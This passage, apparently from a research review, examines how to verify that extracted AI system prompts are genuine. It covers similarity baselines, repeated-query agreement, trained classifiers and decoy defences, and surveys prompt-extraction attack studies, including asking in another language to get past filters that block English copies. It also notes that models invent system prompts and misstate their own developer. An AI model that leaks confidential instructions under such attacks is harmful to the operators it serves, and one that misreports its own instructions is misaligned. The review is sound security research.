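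Yang and colleagues obtained much higher embedding scores for replies that their judge considered almost free of leakage. Their defence, AREA, strengthens the model's attention to the instruction not to reveal its prompt. With AREA, the average judge ratings were 1.57 for Llama-2 and 2.06 for a Mistral model, close to the minimum of 1, but embedding similarity was still 0.41 and 0.39. When the researchers read the replies, they found that these models often explained or justified their refusals, and they attribute the higher similarity to that language. Llama-3.1, which refused more briefly, had an embedding similarity of 0.13.

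A reply that discloses little can score from about 0.01 to 0.41, depending on the study and on how the model words its replies. The studies may also have used different embedding models and prompts. An invented system prompt resembles a real one more than a refusal does, so its baseline score is probably higher still, but this still needs to be measured. The similarity scores in *Just Ask* need the same kind of baseline.

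A researcher could easily measure the baseline similarity between unrelated prompts by taking known prompts from different products and scoring every pair with the embedding model that scored the candidates. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has 50 prompts, enough for 1,225 pairs. The full range of scores is more useful than the average because a convincing candidate should score higher than nearly all the unrelated pairs.

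Two further comparisons would make the test harder to pass by accident. One compares prompts for similar products, such as two library chatbots, which are more alike because they share a subject. The other compares real prompts with the texts that models invent in the empty-prompt control.

With a typical floor $f$, a score $s$ can be rescaled so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

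$$s'=\frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

In a hypothetical example, a score of 0.80 rescales to 0.75 if the floor is 0.20, but to only 0.33 if the floor is 0.70. The rescaled score is still not the probability that a candidate is genuine.

Overlap scores also have a floor above zero. The wholly invented library candidate has a text recall of 0.14 because it shares "You are", "assistant" and "Do not" with the real prompt. This score is within the range that Nayan and colleagues found when no complete prompt leaked, but a single made-up example cannot establish a general value for the floor.

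### How the definition of success changes the results

The four recent studies that supply most of this evidence define success or leakage differently, including in how they treat a complete copy of the prompt with invented rules added.

| Study | Measure when the prompt is known | Complete copy plus invented rules |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Success at a cosine of 0.9 or more; other scores given separately | Depends on how much the additions change the embedding |
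| Jawad and Brunel | Text recall of 0.9 or more, or a judge's yes; both rates given | Passes on recall; the judge's instructions appear to allow it |
| Yang and colleagues | Average judge rating and average embedding similarity, with no pass mark | The judge's instructions do not cover it |
| Nayan and colleagues | Exact match, substring match, embedding similarity and Rouge-L | Passes substring match, fails exact match |

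The choice of measure made a moderate difference in the work of Das and colleagues, who tried one extraction method on 254 short role descriptions. With Llama-3, 98 per cent of the extractions succeeded by cosine similarity and 87 per cent by a strict exact match. With Falcon-3, the figures were 85 and 72 per cent. Roughly one extraction in eight therefore passed the similarity threshold without being an exact copy.

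Jawad and Brunel's two measures disagree far more. The GPT-5-mini result mentioned at the start comes from politely worded requests and 30 synthetic system prompts. Rounded to the nearest per cent, 0 per cent of replies reached a text recall of 0.9, but the judge accepted 54 per cent. Paraphrasing is the most likely explanation, but an overgenerous judge would produce the same pattern, and the published rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

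The choice of measure also changes which model looks safer. With a larger and more varied set of requests, measured by text recall, GPT-5-mini leaked its prompt in 2 per cent of attempts and GPT-4o-mini in 15 per cent. By the judge's verdict, the rates were 42 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 27 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

Rankings of defences can also reverse depending on the metric. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, AREA had a better judge rating than PromptKeeper (1.57 against 2.58, where lower means less leakage) but a worse embedding similarity (0.41 against 0.36). The judge rating is probably the better measure here, because the researchers traced AREA's higher similarity to the wording of refusals. They describe both scores as proxies and suggest also testing whether an extracted prompt is useful, such as for cloning the application.

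Exact match can make defences look more alike than they are. Nayan and colleagues tested their own defence, AdvGuard, on Qwen2.5 against LeakAgent, an automated extraction method. The exact-match scores were 0.01 for AdvGuard, 0.00 for PromptKeeper and 0.04 for a method that obscures the prompt. Their Rouge-L scores were 0.52, 0.34 and 0.61, respectively. The paper's abstract gives only exact and substring figures for AdvGuard's leakage, which leaves out the overlap measured by Rouge-L.

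Some conclusions hold under either measure. Jawad and Brunel's own defence adds a protective passage to the end of the system prompt. With this defence, the rate of successful extraction across their main tests stayed at or below 7 per cent by text recall and 13 per cent by the judge's verdict. They had tuned the passage to reduce text recall, so the judge's verdict provides a separate check.

Their results for a decoy prompt are harder to interpret. On GPT-4.1-mini with one set of prompts, adding a decoy raised the success rate from 45 to 51 per cent by text recall but lowered it from 42 to 21 per cent by the judge's verdict. With the decoy in place, at least 30 per cent of attempts therefore produced a reply that matched 90 per cent or more of the real prompt's tokens but that the judge rejected. The judge may have rejected these replies because they contained the decoy next to the real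 prompt. If so, recall is the measure that matters to an operator who wants to keep the prompt secret. The judge's verdict matters more to someone who plans to publish the reply as the system prompt, because part of the text would be false.

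## What agreement across repeated attempts shows

Someone who doesn't know the true prompt can still compare candidates with each other. If a chatbot returns the same text on different days and in answer to differently worded requests, it is natural to conclude that the text is really in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues reason that when several extractions from one service agree, the model is less likely to have made them up.

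*Just Ask* relies on the same idea. It measures how well candidates agree when one query is repeated (self-consistency) and when different queries are used (cross-query consistency), then averages the two scores and counts 0.7 or more as a success.

### The premises

Agreement across repeated attempts is evidence that an extracted prompt is genuine only if the real prompt is the same on every attempt, the model reports it in much the same way each time, and invented prompts vary.

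The first is mostly true over a few hours and less so over months. The prompt that Anthropic posted for Claude 3 contained the current date, so a perfect copy made the next day would differ from it. *AISPA* compared 88 collected prompts with other, independently maintained collections and found a match for the same product for 50 of them. Only 22 of those 50 overlapped by more than 70 per cent, and 8 were nearly identical. Matched prompts differed in date and scope, and sometimes the closest match was for another generation of the product. For example, a Grok-1 prompt matched one for Grok-2. So disagreement between two collectors is weak evidence against either text.

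The second premise can fail even when the prompt has not changed. A model may copy its prompt on one attempt, paraphrase it on the next and refuse on the third. Comparing the wording would show disagreement, even though nothing in the replies was false.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A model that invents a prompt from scratch can begin in many ways, and a different first sentence tends to lead to different rules. But training can also give a model a standard answer to questions about its instructions. If the model gives nearly the same invented text every time, the text is a consistent confabulation, and repeating the request will not expose it.

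### Agreement as a likelihood ratio

The value of agreement depends on how much more often it occurs with genuine texts than with invented ones. A likelihood ratio expresses this:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{invented})}$$

After the test, the odds that the text is genuine equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

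Suppose someone asks the library's chatbot for its system prompt ten times, and counts the candidates as agreeing if the same text appears in at least seven replies. If the text is genuine and the model returns it in 90 per cent of replies, the chance of agreement is 98.7 per cent. If the model makes up its answer afresh each time, and its most frequent invention appears in 30 per cent of replies, the chance is 1.1 per cent. Agreement is therefore about 93 times as likely in the first case, and someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now be about 99 per cent sure that the text is genuine.

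Now suppose the text is a default self-description, which the model gives in 80 per cent of replies whether or not it has a prompt. The text then passes the same test 88 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.1.

Usually nobody knows whether an invented text will be a stable self-description or one the model writes anew on each attempt. The middle row below assumes that one in five is a stable self-description.

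| If the text is invented | Chance of agreement | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is genuine, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it afresh each time | 1.1% | 93 | 99% |
| One in five is a stable self-description | 18% | 5.4 | 84% |
| It is always a stable self-description | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |

More repeats don't solve the problem. With the same 70 per cent rule and a thousand replies, the ratio in the middle row would still be about 5, because a stable self-description would meet the rule however many replies were collected. The ratio can even fall below 1. If a model paraphrases its real prompt differently each time but recites its self-description word for word, exact agreement is evidence against the text being genuine.

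These rates are made up, but the empty-prompt control can provide a real estimate of the denominator, which is how often the model produces a stable text when it has no prompt. It is best to calculate the ratio separately for each sentence. "You are a helpful assistant" will probably have a ratio near 1, while a sentence giving the closing time on Fridays may have a very high one, even if both come from the same reply.

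### How stable errors are

Research on factual errors gives some idea of how often models repeat a mistake. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions and varied the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as changing the order of the options. On a question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, Llama3-8B changed its answer when the order changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

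Two models can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how often they change their answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct each got about 35 per cent right, but Llama2 changed its answer on 61 per cent of the questions and Llama3 on only 31 per cent. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same across attempts.

The researchers then tested four methods for detecting hallucinations, all of which estimate the model's uncertainty. For each of the 16 models, they tested whether each method's average score differed between correct and incorrect answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones. They concluded that the methods detect whether answers are consistent rather than whether they are correct.

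Their figures support a slightly weaker claim. Four methods and three sets of questions gave 12 comparisons. At the 5 per cent significance level, the scores separated consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 of them and correct from incorrect answers in 6. So the scores do indicate correctness to some extent, but much less reliably than consistency. In one comparison, a method adapted from SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's answers with each other, separated correct from incorrect answers but narrowly failed to separate consistent from inconsistent ones. Ganesh and colleagues note that averaging may hide some of the methods' predictive power, and that they tested basic methods, not the newest ones.

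The models in that study are old, but newer ones also repeat their errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports on 265,000 answers, 50 for each case. In one set of results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, self-consistency (agreement among a model's repeated answers) was high in 77 per cent of entries, and 48 per cent of those were wrong. An exploratory check on three Claude models found the same overconfidence, and models from different companies shared confident errors more often than chance would explain. So if two companies' models return the same "system prompt", they may have learned the same text.

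None of these percentages apply to system prompts. Two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question can easily match because there are only a few options, while two invented pages of instructions can differ in far more ways. The studies do show that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and that consistency varies by model and subject.

### Kinds of agreement, from weakest to strongest

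Agreement is worth more when the attempts have less in common. In rough order:

1. **The same query, repeated in one conversation.** This is worth almost nothing. The first reply is now in the context, and the model can copy it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the service resets between queries.
2. **The same query in new conversations.** The model can no longer copy its earlier reply, but the wording of the request may still steer it towards the same invention. A request for a numbered list of rules will tend to produce one.
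3. **The same query from new accounts.** This removes saved preferences and the product's memory of earlier chats. It helps to show that a text isn't peculiar to one user. It does little against a consistent confabulation, because the same model answers everyone.
4. **Different queries, each in a new conversation.** Inventions that depend on the wording of the request should now disagree.
5. **Different languages, translated back.** The text must now survive a change of language as well as a change of wording.

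Querying Step3 in different ways would have revealed a problem, but not the right answer. Most kinds of request made it name DeepSeek, so a majority vote would have selected that wrong answer.

The queries also have to differ in more than phrasing. Zhang and colleagues used 105 queries for most of their models, but they wrote only five by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase those to produce the other hundred. Agreement across the 105 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across 105 independently written queries would be.

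Back-translation means asking for the prompt in another language and translating the reply into English with a separate tool. Zhang and colleagues used it mainly to get past filters that block English copies of a prompt. With Bing Chat, asking for a Japanese version worked after the same request in English had failed. They also used it as a check, and say consistent back-translations make them "somewhat confident" of a match.

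Asking the question in several languages can expose a false self-description, because the false answer may depend on the language. In Chinese, for example, Google's Bard named Baidu as its developer. But a self-description that the model has learned as a set of facts can still come out the same in every language.

Agreement across languages also makes random omissions, such as the three sentences missing from the Claude 3 text, unlikely, but a model could still skip the same passages every time.

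### Wording, length and temperature

If two candidates from the library's chatbot both tell the assistant to be helpful and polite, they agree on something that nearly every invented prompt contains. It is different if both call the assistant Alder, close the library at 18:00 on Fridays and limit answers to 80 words. Let $q$ be the chance that two separate inventions coincide on one such detail. If the details are independent, the chance that they coincide on all $k$ of them is

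$$q^k$$

If $q$ is one in ten and there are three details, the chance of coincidence is one in a thousand. When a long text matches word for word across attempts, the phrasing, the order of the rules and even the spelling mistakes are further details, so the chance soon becomes negligible.

The value of $q$ depends on what the model tends to invent, which a reader can misjudge. If a model that invents a word limit nearly always chooses 100 words, then finding a 100-word limit in two candidates is only weak evidence that the limit is genuine, even if the number looks arbitrary.

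Long, exact agreement shows that the model is reproducing a fixed text, but not whether that text is in its system prompt or was learned in training. For instance, Richard Weiss's repeated generations from Claude 4.5 Opus pointed to a real document, but Anthropic had used it in training, not as a system prompt.

Agreement in gist, which *Just Ask* measures with embeddings, is weaker evidence, because two differently worded lists of ordinary safety rules could score well.

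The sampling temperature also affects how much agreement to expect. This setting controls how far chance enters into the choice of the next token. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, then at temperature $T$ the probability becomes

$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. As the temperature approaches 0, the model almost always picks the likeliest token.

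In a hypothetical example, a text has 35 words, the same length as the library's prompt, and each word counts as one token. A model copying the text gives the right word a probability of 0.999 at every step, while a model composing it gives its most likely word 0.7 and one alternative 0.3. The table shows the chance that a reply uses the most likely word at every step.

| Temperature | Copying | Composing |
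|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.0004% |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Near 0 | About 100% | About 100% |

Ten identical replies at a temperature near 0 are almost no evidence that an extracted prompt is genuine, because an invented text would repeat as well. At a temperature of 1, they are good evidence that the model isn't making up the text as it goes, but they don't rule out text memorized in training, since each token of a thoroughly learned sentence may also have a probability of 0.999.

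*Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes an established check in which a model answers a question once at temperature 0 and then several more times at temperature 1. The system returns the first answer if at least half of the later ones support it, and otherwise declines to answer. Another model compares the answers with the instruction to "Ignore factual correctness entirely," so an answer that passes is stable but can still be false.

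The same procedure would suit extraction. One would take a candidate at temperature 0, then check which of its sentences recur at temperature 1. But ordinary chat products rarely let users set the temperature, and without knowing it, one can't say how surprising a given amount of agreement is. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) likewise say that self-consistency checks depend heavily on varied prompts and on how the answers are sampled, and that they do poorly on subtle factual errors. A candidate that always gives the same wrong closing time, 17:00, would be an example.

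### Three texts that pass the test

A made-up prompt can pass every repetition test if the model produces the same one each time. Suppose the library's chatbot has no system prompt, but training has given the model a fixed list of rules about politeness, privacy and medical advice. The chatbot returns that list to every user, however they ask, and in Finnish if someone asks for Finnish. The empty-prompt control is the way to catch this.

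A memorised older prompt, though this case is still undocumented, could produce even stronger agreement, matching word for word over several pages. Finding the same text in an archive of leaks wouldn't show whether the prompt is current, because the operator may still be using it or the model may have learned it from the archive. The empty-prompt control would miss a memorised prompt that the model recalls only when given a cue, such as the product's name.

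With a decoy prompt, the model copies false text from its context, and that text can be as long, specific and stable across attempts as the real instructions. The same model won't return the decoy when run with an empty prompt, so the decoy also passes that control test.

Yang and colleagues tested a simple decoy on three open models. It adds a conspicuous false instruction, such as one that makes the model a superhero who wants to save the world. A judge model rated how much of the real prompt the replies revealed, from 1 to 10:

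| Model | Decoy | Only an instruction not to reveal the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 5.51 | 4.73 |
| Llama-3.1 | 6.20 | 6.14 |
| Mistral | 5.25 | 5.76 |

Overall, the decoy protected the real prompt no better than an ordinary instruction to keep it secret. This is somewhat reassuring for someone who has extracted a text, because the real prompt often came out anyway. But the averages don't show how many replies contained only the decoy, and an operator could write a much less obvious decoy. The most useful way to repeat the extraction here is to vary the query. If some queries return text about a superhero and others return library rules, there are at least two texts to explain.

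### The check on 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications whose prompts they did not know, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They took their extraction queries from public security communities. Where developers could not confirm a leak, the researchers counted one if at least 7 of 10 replies to the same query had consistent content and two reviewers agreed. By these rules, 1,064 applications leaked, between 162 and 187 on each platform.

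The study does not report how many of those cases the developers confirmed and how many rest on the repeats. Its Appendix A gives the number of developers contacted, 368, and describes some of the replies, but doesn't give the number who replied. Even if all 368 had confirmed one application each, 696 cases, or 65 per cent, would rest on repetition and the reviewers' judgement. The true share is probably higher, because it is unlikely that every developer replied.

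The repeats test self-consistency in gist, which is one of the weaker forms of agreement. The procedure has no empty-prompt control and does not require different queries to agree. Passing by luck also becomes more likely as the number of queries grows. At the hypothetical rates used earlier, an invented text has a 1.1 per cent chance of passing on one query, but about a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in 50 independent queries. The two reviewers guard against this, but they read the same logs, and a model can write a prompt that looks right to both of them.

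Still, the overall finding that most of these applications leak their prompts is probably sound. Yang and colleagues report that every leaked prompt specified the application's main task and gave rules for how it should operate, which a general self-description would not include. A model might expand a real prompt of one or two lines into such rules, so there is more reason to doubt particular sentences in the leaked prompts than the number of applications that leaked.

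In the study, about 52 per cent of the leaking applications had instructions against revealing the prompt. This figure is more doubtful than the other, because models that invent system prompts may well add such an instruction, since people expect one. If some of the instructions were invented, the true figure is lower.

The developers' actions are better evidence than agreement across repeated attempts. A travel-planning application's prompt contained a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service. After the researchers reported the leak, the developer cancelled the key, which would have made little sense if the model had invented it.

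## Classifiers that estimate whether an extraction succeeded

Zhang and colleagues ran extractions on services whose prompts they knew, then trained a model to predict, from the candidates alone, how much of the prompt each one contained. This let them learn from data how much agreement is enough, rather than guess a threshold such as "the same text in seven replies out of ten".

### How the estimator works

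The trained model is a version of DeBERTa, a language model that reads a text and gives it a score instead of writing a reply. The procedure has six steps:

1. Send several different extraction queries to a service with a known prompt, and collect the candidates $e_1,\dots,e_k$.
2. Join the candidates in random order, with a separator between them.
3. Train DeBERTa to predict what share of the true prompt's tokens the first candidate contains. The other candidates serve as evidence.
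4. Reshuffle and repeat. The researchers made 16,000 training examples this way, so they had fewer than 16,000 separate extractions.
5. For a service with an unknown prompt, collect candidates in the same way. Put each one first in turn, and average its predictions over eight random orders of the others.
6. Take the candidate with the highest average as the guess, and accept it if the score is above 90 per cent.

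In symbols, with $f$ for the trained model and $\pi$ for a random order of the other candidates:

$$P(e_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(e_i\mid \pi(e_{j\neq i}))\big]\qquad g=\arg\max_{e_i}P(e_i)$$

The score $P(e_i)$ is a prediction of the share of the prompt that a candidate contains, not a probability. Training penalised the squared error, which pushes a model towards predicting the average outcome. A score of 0.5 could therefore belong to a candidate that almost certainly contains half the prompt, or to one that is equally likely to contain all of it or none.

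In use, the estimator relies only on the candidates, so a consistent confabulation can still produce a falsely high estimate. A classifier could learn to recognise typical inventions if its training data included them. But every service in this study had a prompt, so the data included no candidates from a model without one. For such a model, the share of the prompt leaked is undefined, but the estimator would still return a number.

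### The test and its results

Zhang and colleagues tested the estimator on prompts from three collections that they had kept out of training. One contained short task instructions, another contained opening messages to ChatGPT that people had shared on the website ShareGPT, and the third contained descriptions of roles, such as a food critic. The 11 models, all from 2023, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Alpaca-7B, five versions of Vicuna and three of Llama-2.

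Two measures describe how well such a test works. Classifier recall is the share of genuine candidates that the test accepts, and classifier precision is the share of accepted candidates that are genuine. Text recall and text precision are separate measures that compare the words of two texts.

In the main results, classifier precision was above 90 per cent on all three collections for every model except Alpaca-7B, which reached 80 per cent. A guess counted as genuine if it contained at least 90 per cent of the true prompt's tokens.

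Many of these prompts are easier to authenticate than a typical system prompt because they contain details that a model is unlikely to invent twice. For instance, one ShareGPT message asks how to send data from a particular microcontroller to an online database.

### Comparison with a simple overlap rule

An earlier version of the work shows how much the training adds. Zhang and Ippolito (2023), in *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets*, used five queries and a DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned on 1,500 extractions. They compared it with a rule that needs no training. The rule scores each candidate by its overlap with whichever other candidate it resembles most, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences:

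$$P_{\text{BLEU}}(e_i)\propto\max_{j\neq i}\big[\text{BLEU}(e_i,e_j)+\text{BLEU}(e_j,e_i)\big]$$

Taking the best match keeps one failed query from lowering a good candidate's score. The table gives classifier precision and recall, in per cent, on prompts outside the development set.

| Model and prompts | DeBERTa precision | DeBERTa recall | BLEU precision | BLEU recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, ShareGPT | 76.1 | 47.5 | 84.0 | 28.5 |
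| Vicuna-13B, roles | 86.6 | 65.2 | 92.1 | 42.5 |
| GPT-3.5, ShareGPT | 87.3 | 70.1 | 89.9 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5, roles | 87.9 | 81.3 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4, ShareGPT | 84.4 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4, roles | 86.9 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 53.3 |

The trained classifier found many more of the genuine candidates than the overlap rule did, but the candidates it accepted were not consistently more likely to be genuine. Someone who wants to avoid publishing an invented prompt, and doesn't mind rejecting some real ones, would have done about as well with the overlap rule.

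DeBERTa's precision was lower on new material. For Vicuna, it was 94.5 per cent on the ShareGPT development set, part of which supplied the training data, but 76.1 per cent on new messages from the same website. For GPT-4, it fell from 93.8 to 84.4 per cent. Some drop is normal when a classifier is used outside its training data, but here the models and the kind of text were the same. Precision may fall further on commercial system prompts and newer models, where both are different.

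The later version has higher precision, but the researchers also changed the queries, the training target and the definition of success, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

### Accepted texts can contain inventions

The later estimator is trained to predict the share of the true prompt that leaked, so its score, like text recall, does not reflect added text.

Zhang and colleagues print some guesses that score close to their 90 per cent threshold. One real prompt calls for a single letter that depends on whether three statements are true. The guess contains 90.7 per cent of the prompt's tokens but adds an instruction to write a program. Another guess replaces "greater than or equal to 0.5" with "greater than 0.5" and still scores 90.9 per cent.

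In a third example, GPT-4 copied both sentences of a prompt about anagrams correctly, then added two sentences from the extraction query as if they were part of the prompt. That guess scores 100 per cent. The model copied the extra sentences from its context, so they are not confabulations in the usual sense, but a reader who took the guess for the system prompt would be wrong about half of its sentences.

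Newer measures can also fail to penalise invented content. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, score reconstructed prompts partly by the share of the original's structural keywords they contain. One reconstruction of a warehouse bot's prompt scored 100 per cent even though it gave the bot duties concerning supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance, none of which appear in the original.

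### How the share of genuine candidates changes the result

Classifier precision depends on the material as well as on the classifier. Let $s$ be the share of candidates that are genuine, $r$ the classifier recall and $a$ the false-alarm rate, which is the share of candidates that are not genuine but that the test accepts anyway. Then:

$$\text{classifier precision}=\frac{r\,s}{r\,s+a\,(1-s)}$$

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and someone gives it 1,000 candidates.

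| Genuine candidates | Genuine and accepted | Invented and accepted | Classifier precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 5 | 99% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but its precision depends on the share of candidates that are genuine. Almost all the prompts it accepts are genuine when nine candidates in ten are, but a third are made up when only one in ten is genuine. To reach 95 per cent precision in the second case, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent.

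In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, most guesses were genuine before the classifier looked at them. For three of the models, the shares in per cent were:

| Model | Task instructions | ShareGPT | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Vicuna-1.3-33B | 97.8 | 85.4 | 97.4 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 99.8 | 91.8 | 94.1 |

Accepting every guess from Llama-2-chat-70B would have given a precision of at least 92 per cent on each collection, so a precision above 90 per cent for that model is no evidence that the estimator can distinguish copies of the prompt from other guesses.

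Alpaca-7B is more informative because it was the only model that often failed to reveal its prompt. Averaged over the collections, 68 per cent of its guesses were genuine, which is odds of about 2 to 1. At a precision of 80 per cent, the odds for guesses the classifier accepted were 4 to 1, so acceptance only about doubled the odds.

The high success rates also leave few failures for measuring the classifier's false-alarm rate. Extraction from Llama-2-chat-70B failed for nine of the 153 role descriptions. Even if the classifier rejected all nine, the formula for control runs would give a 95 per cent upper limit of 28 per cent on its false-alarm rate.

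The failures may also have been easy to spot. In one published example, GPT-4 was trying to follow the hidden prompt, so it replied that it had no text to analyse and asked for some. A classifier can reject that reply without being able to recognise an invented prompt.

### What share to expect in practice

Disclosure rates for planted secrets vary widely between studies. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character string in a system prompt and told each model to protect it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then obtained the string from 296 of 363 models (82 per cent). By contrast, in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers sent eight models 160 direct requests for a secret number or the whole prompt, and none of the replies revealed the number.

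These rates are not directly comparable. The first counts models that gave in at least once to a persistent tester, while the second counts single replies. The 160 replies were also refusals or denials, which don't look like system prompts. A classifier's precision depends on the share of genuine texts among replies that do look like prompts, and neither study measured that share. It would be very low for a model that refuses real disclosures but sometimes invents a prompt, and according to the formula, this would reduce the classifier's precision.

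Zoppi Serpa and colleagues needed no estimator because they could check for a string placed in the system prompt. The string had about $5\times10^{28}$ possible values, so a model could not have produced it by luck, and they kept it out of the questioning agent's context. This method requires control of the system prompt, which an outsider examining a commercial product doesn't have. It also authenticates only the string, not the text around it.

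### Longer prompts and newer models

Zhang and colleagues limited the ShareGPT prompts to 256 tokens. Within this range, the correlation between a prompt's length and the share of it that leaked was only -0.07, so length accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation. This correlation is not a reliable guide to system prompts of several thousand tokens, which are far longer.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o with 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. With a basic extraction method, the similarity between the extracted and true texts declined as the level rose. Besides being longer, the higher-level prompts added tools, step-by-step logic and protective instructions, so any of these differences may have contributed to the decline.

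Long prompts make it harder for the estimator to predict what share of the true prompt a candidate contains. If every candidate stops at the same point, perhaps because the product limits the length of replies, nothing in them indicates how much text follows. Ten identical copies of the first 1,000 tokens would look the same whether the prompt had 1,000 tokens or 4,000. Long prompts also make the estimator's input large, since ten full copies of a 4,000-token prompt come to 40,000 tokens.

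No one appears to have repeated the precision test on a model from 2025 or 2026, or on prompts of several thousand tokens. Li and colleagues compared their method with five others but did not include this estimator. *Just Ask* used a fixed threshold for agreement for its 41 models instead of a trained classifier. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes old models with short prompts, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that a newly leaked prompt is real.

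### Later detectors

Several later methods detect something related to a successful extraction. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, designed a test for the operator, who knows the prompt and wants to stop leaks. For a reply $r$ of $n$ tokens to a query $q$, the test calculates the average log-probability that the model gives to each token when the real prompt $p$ is in its context:

$$M(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log\Pr(r_l\mid p,q,r_1,\dots,r_{l-1})$$

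It then compares how common such a value is among replies written with the prompt and replies written without it. The test's usual setting is meant to let at most 5 per cent of leaking replies pass as safe.

This comes close to testing whether a candidate is genuine, because it concerns where the content came from and not just how it looks. But ordinary replies also depend on the system prompt, as when the library's chatbot tells a visitor the closing time given in its prompt. An outsider also can't run the test, because it requires both the true prompt and the model's token probabilities. Jiang and colleagues evaluated it only on two open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, because commercial interfaces did not provide the necessary probabilities.

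PromptKeeper could also mislead an outsider's classifier. It generates its new replies from a dummy prompt of generic instructions, which the operator asks the model to draft. If the new replies copy the dummy prompt for every query, the DeBERTa estimator will measure high agreement on the wrong text. This follows from how the two methods work, but no experiment seems to have combined them.

LeakGauge, the detector in *The Model's Tell* (2026), separates attacks from harmless requests. On GLM-5.2, a recent open-weight model, its AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. The result is strong, but detecting an attack is different from detecting whether it succeeded, because the model may answer an attack with an invented prompt.

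Li and colleagues use a sign of invention to steer their extraction program. After each query, the program updates its reconstruction and writes itself a note about what is still missing. It then calculates the new words in the reconstruction as a proportion of the earlier ones:

$$IG_i=\frac{|T_i\setminus T_{i-1}|}{|T_{i-1}|}$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of distinct tokens in the reconstruction after query $i$. If the reconstruction keeps gaining many new words while the notes hardly change, the researchers take this as a sign that the model is making up content, and the program starts again with a different approach. This is reasonable, but a model that reveals a long, genuine prompt one section at a time could produce the same pattern.

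### Copying as a general tendency

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *RepeatLeakage* that earlier methods, including the DeBERTa classifier, cannot verify a hidden prompt without the developer's confirmation. They propose relying on how models repeat text. They argue that if a model asked to repeat something copies it from its context, its reply deserves high confidence.

To test this, they gave three open models sentences to complete from knowledge and sentences to repeat, and added noise to the model's representation of the nouns. On one set of facts, the noise lowered Llama-3's average probability for the correct first token from 0.92 to 0.40 when it had to complete the sentence from knowledge, but only from 0.75 to 0.69 when it had to repeat the sentence. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, except that Qwen2 gave odd results when the sentences were questions.

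The experiment supports the view that repeating and recalling are different processes. However, the researchers checked only the first token of the repeated sentence and added the noise to later words, so one would expect a small effect. The experiment also always included a sentence to repeat. The argument is a reason to trust copying when a prompt exists, but it cannot show that a prompt exists or that a particular reply is a copy.

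### Judges with and without the true prompt

A judge that can read the true prompt has a much easier task than any of these estimators. In *Counterfactual Explainable Incremental Prompt Attack Analysis on Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 was given the prompt and decided whether a reply revealed its contents, especially a password. Researchers checked its decisions on 1,000 random attack prompts and agreed with all of them, though finding a known password in a reply is a very simple task for a judge.

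*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024) compared a model judge with Rouge-L recall on a small human-labelled sample and chose Rouge-L for its main experiments. It counts hallucinated replies, like refusals, as no leakage, whereas some other criteria don't specify how to treat hallucinations. The detector in garak, a tool for testing language models, likewise measures how much of a known prompt appears in the output. All of these methods can help developers test their own products, but they can't help someone who has only a leaked text.

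When the true prompt is unavailable, people have so far judged whether an extraction succeeded. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), researchers tested 216 customised versions of ChatGPT, 200 of them made by third parties, and claimed to have extracted 97.2 per cent of the system prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if they obtained the information they wanted, so they were judging their own results, and they stated no way to exclude a convincing invention. Yang and colleagues had a better safeguard because they added separate reviews to their repetition test.

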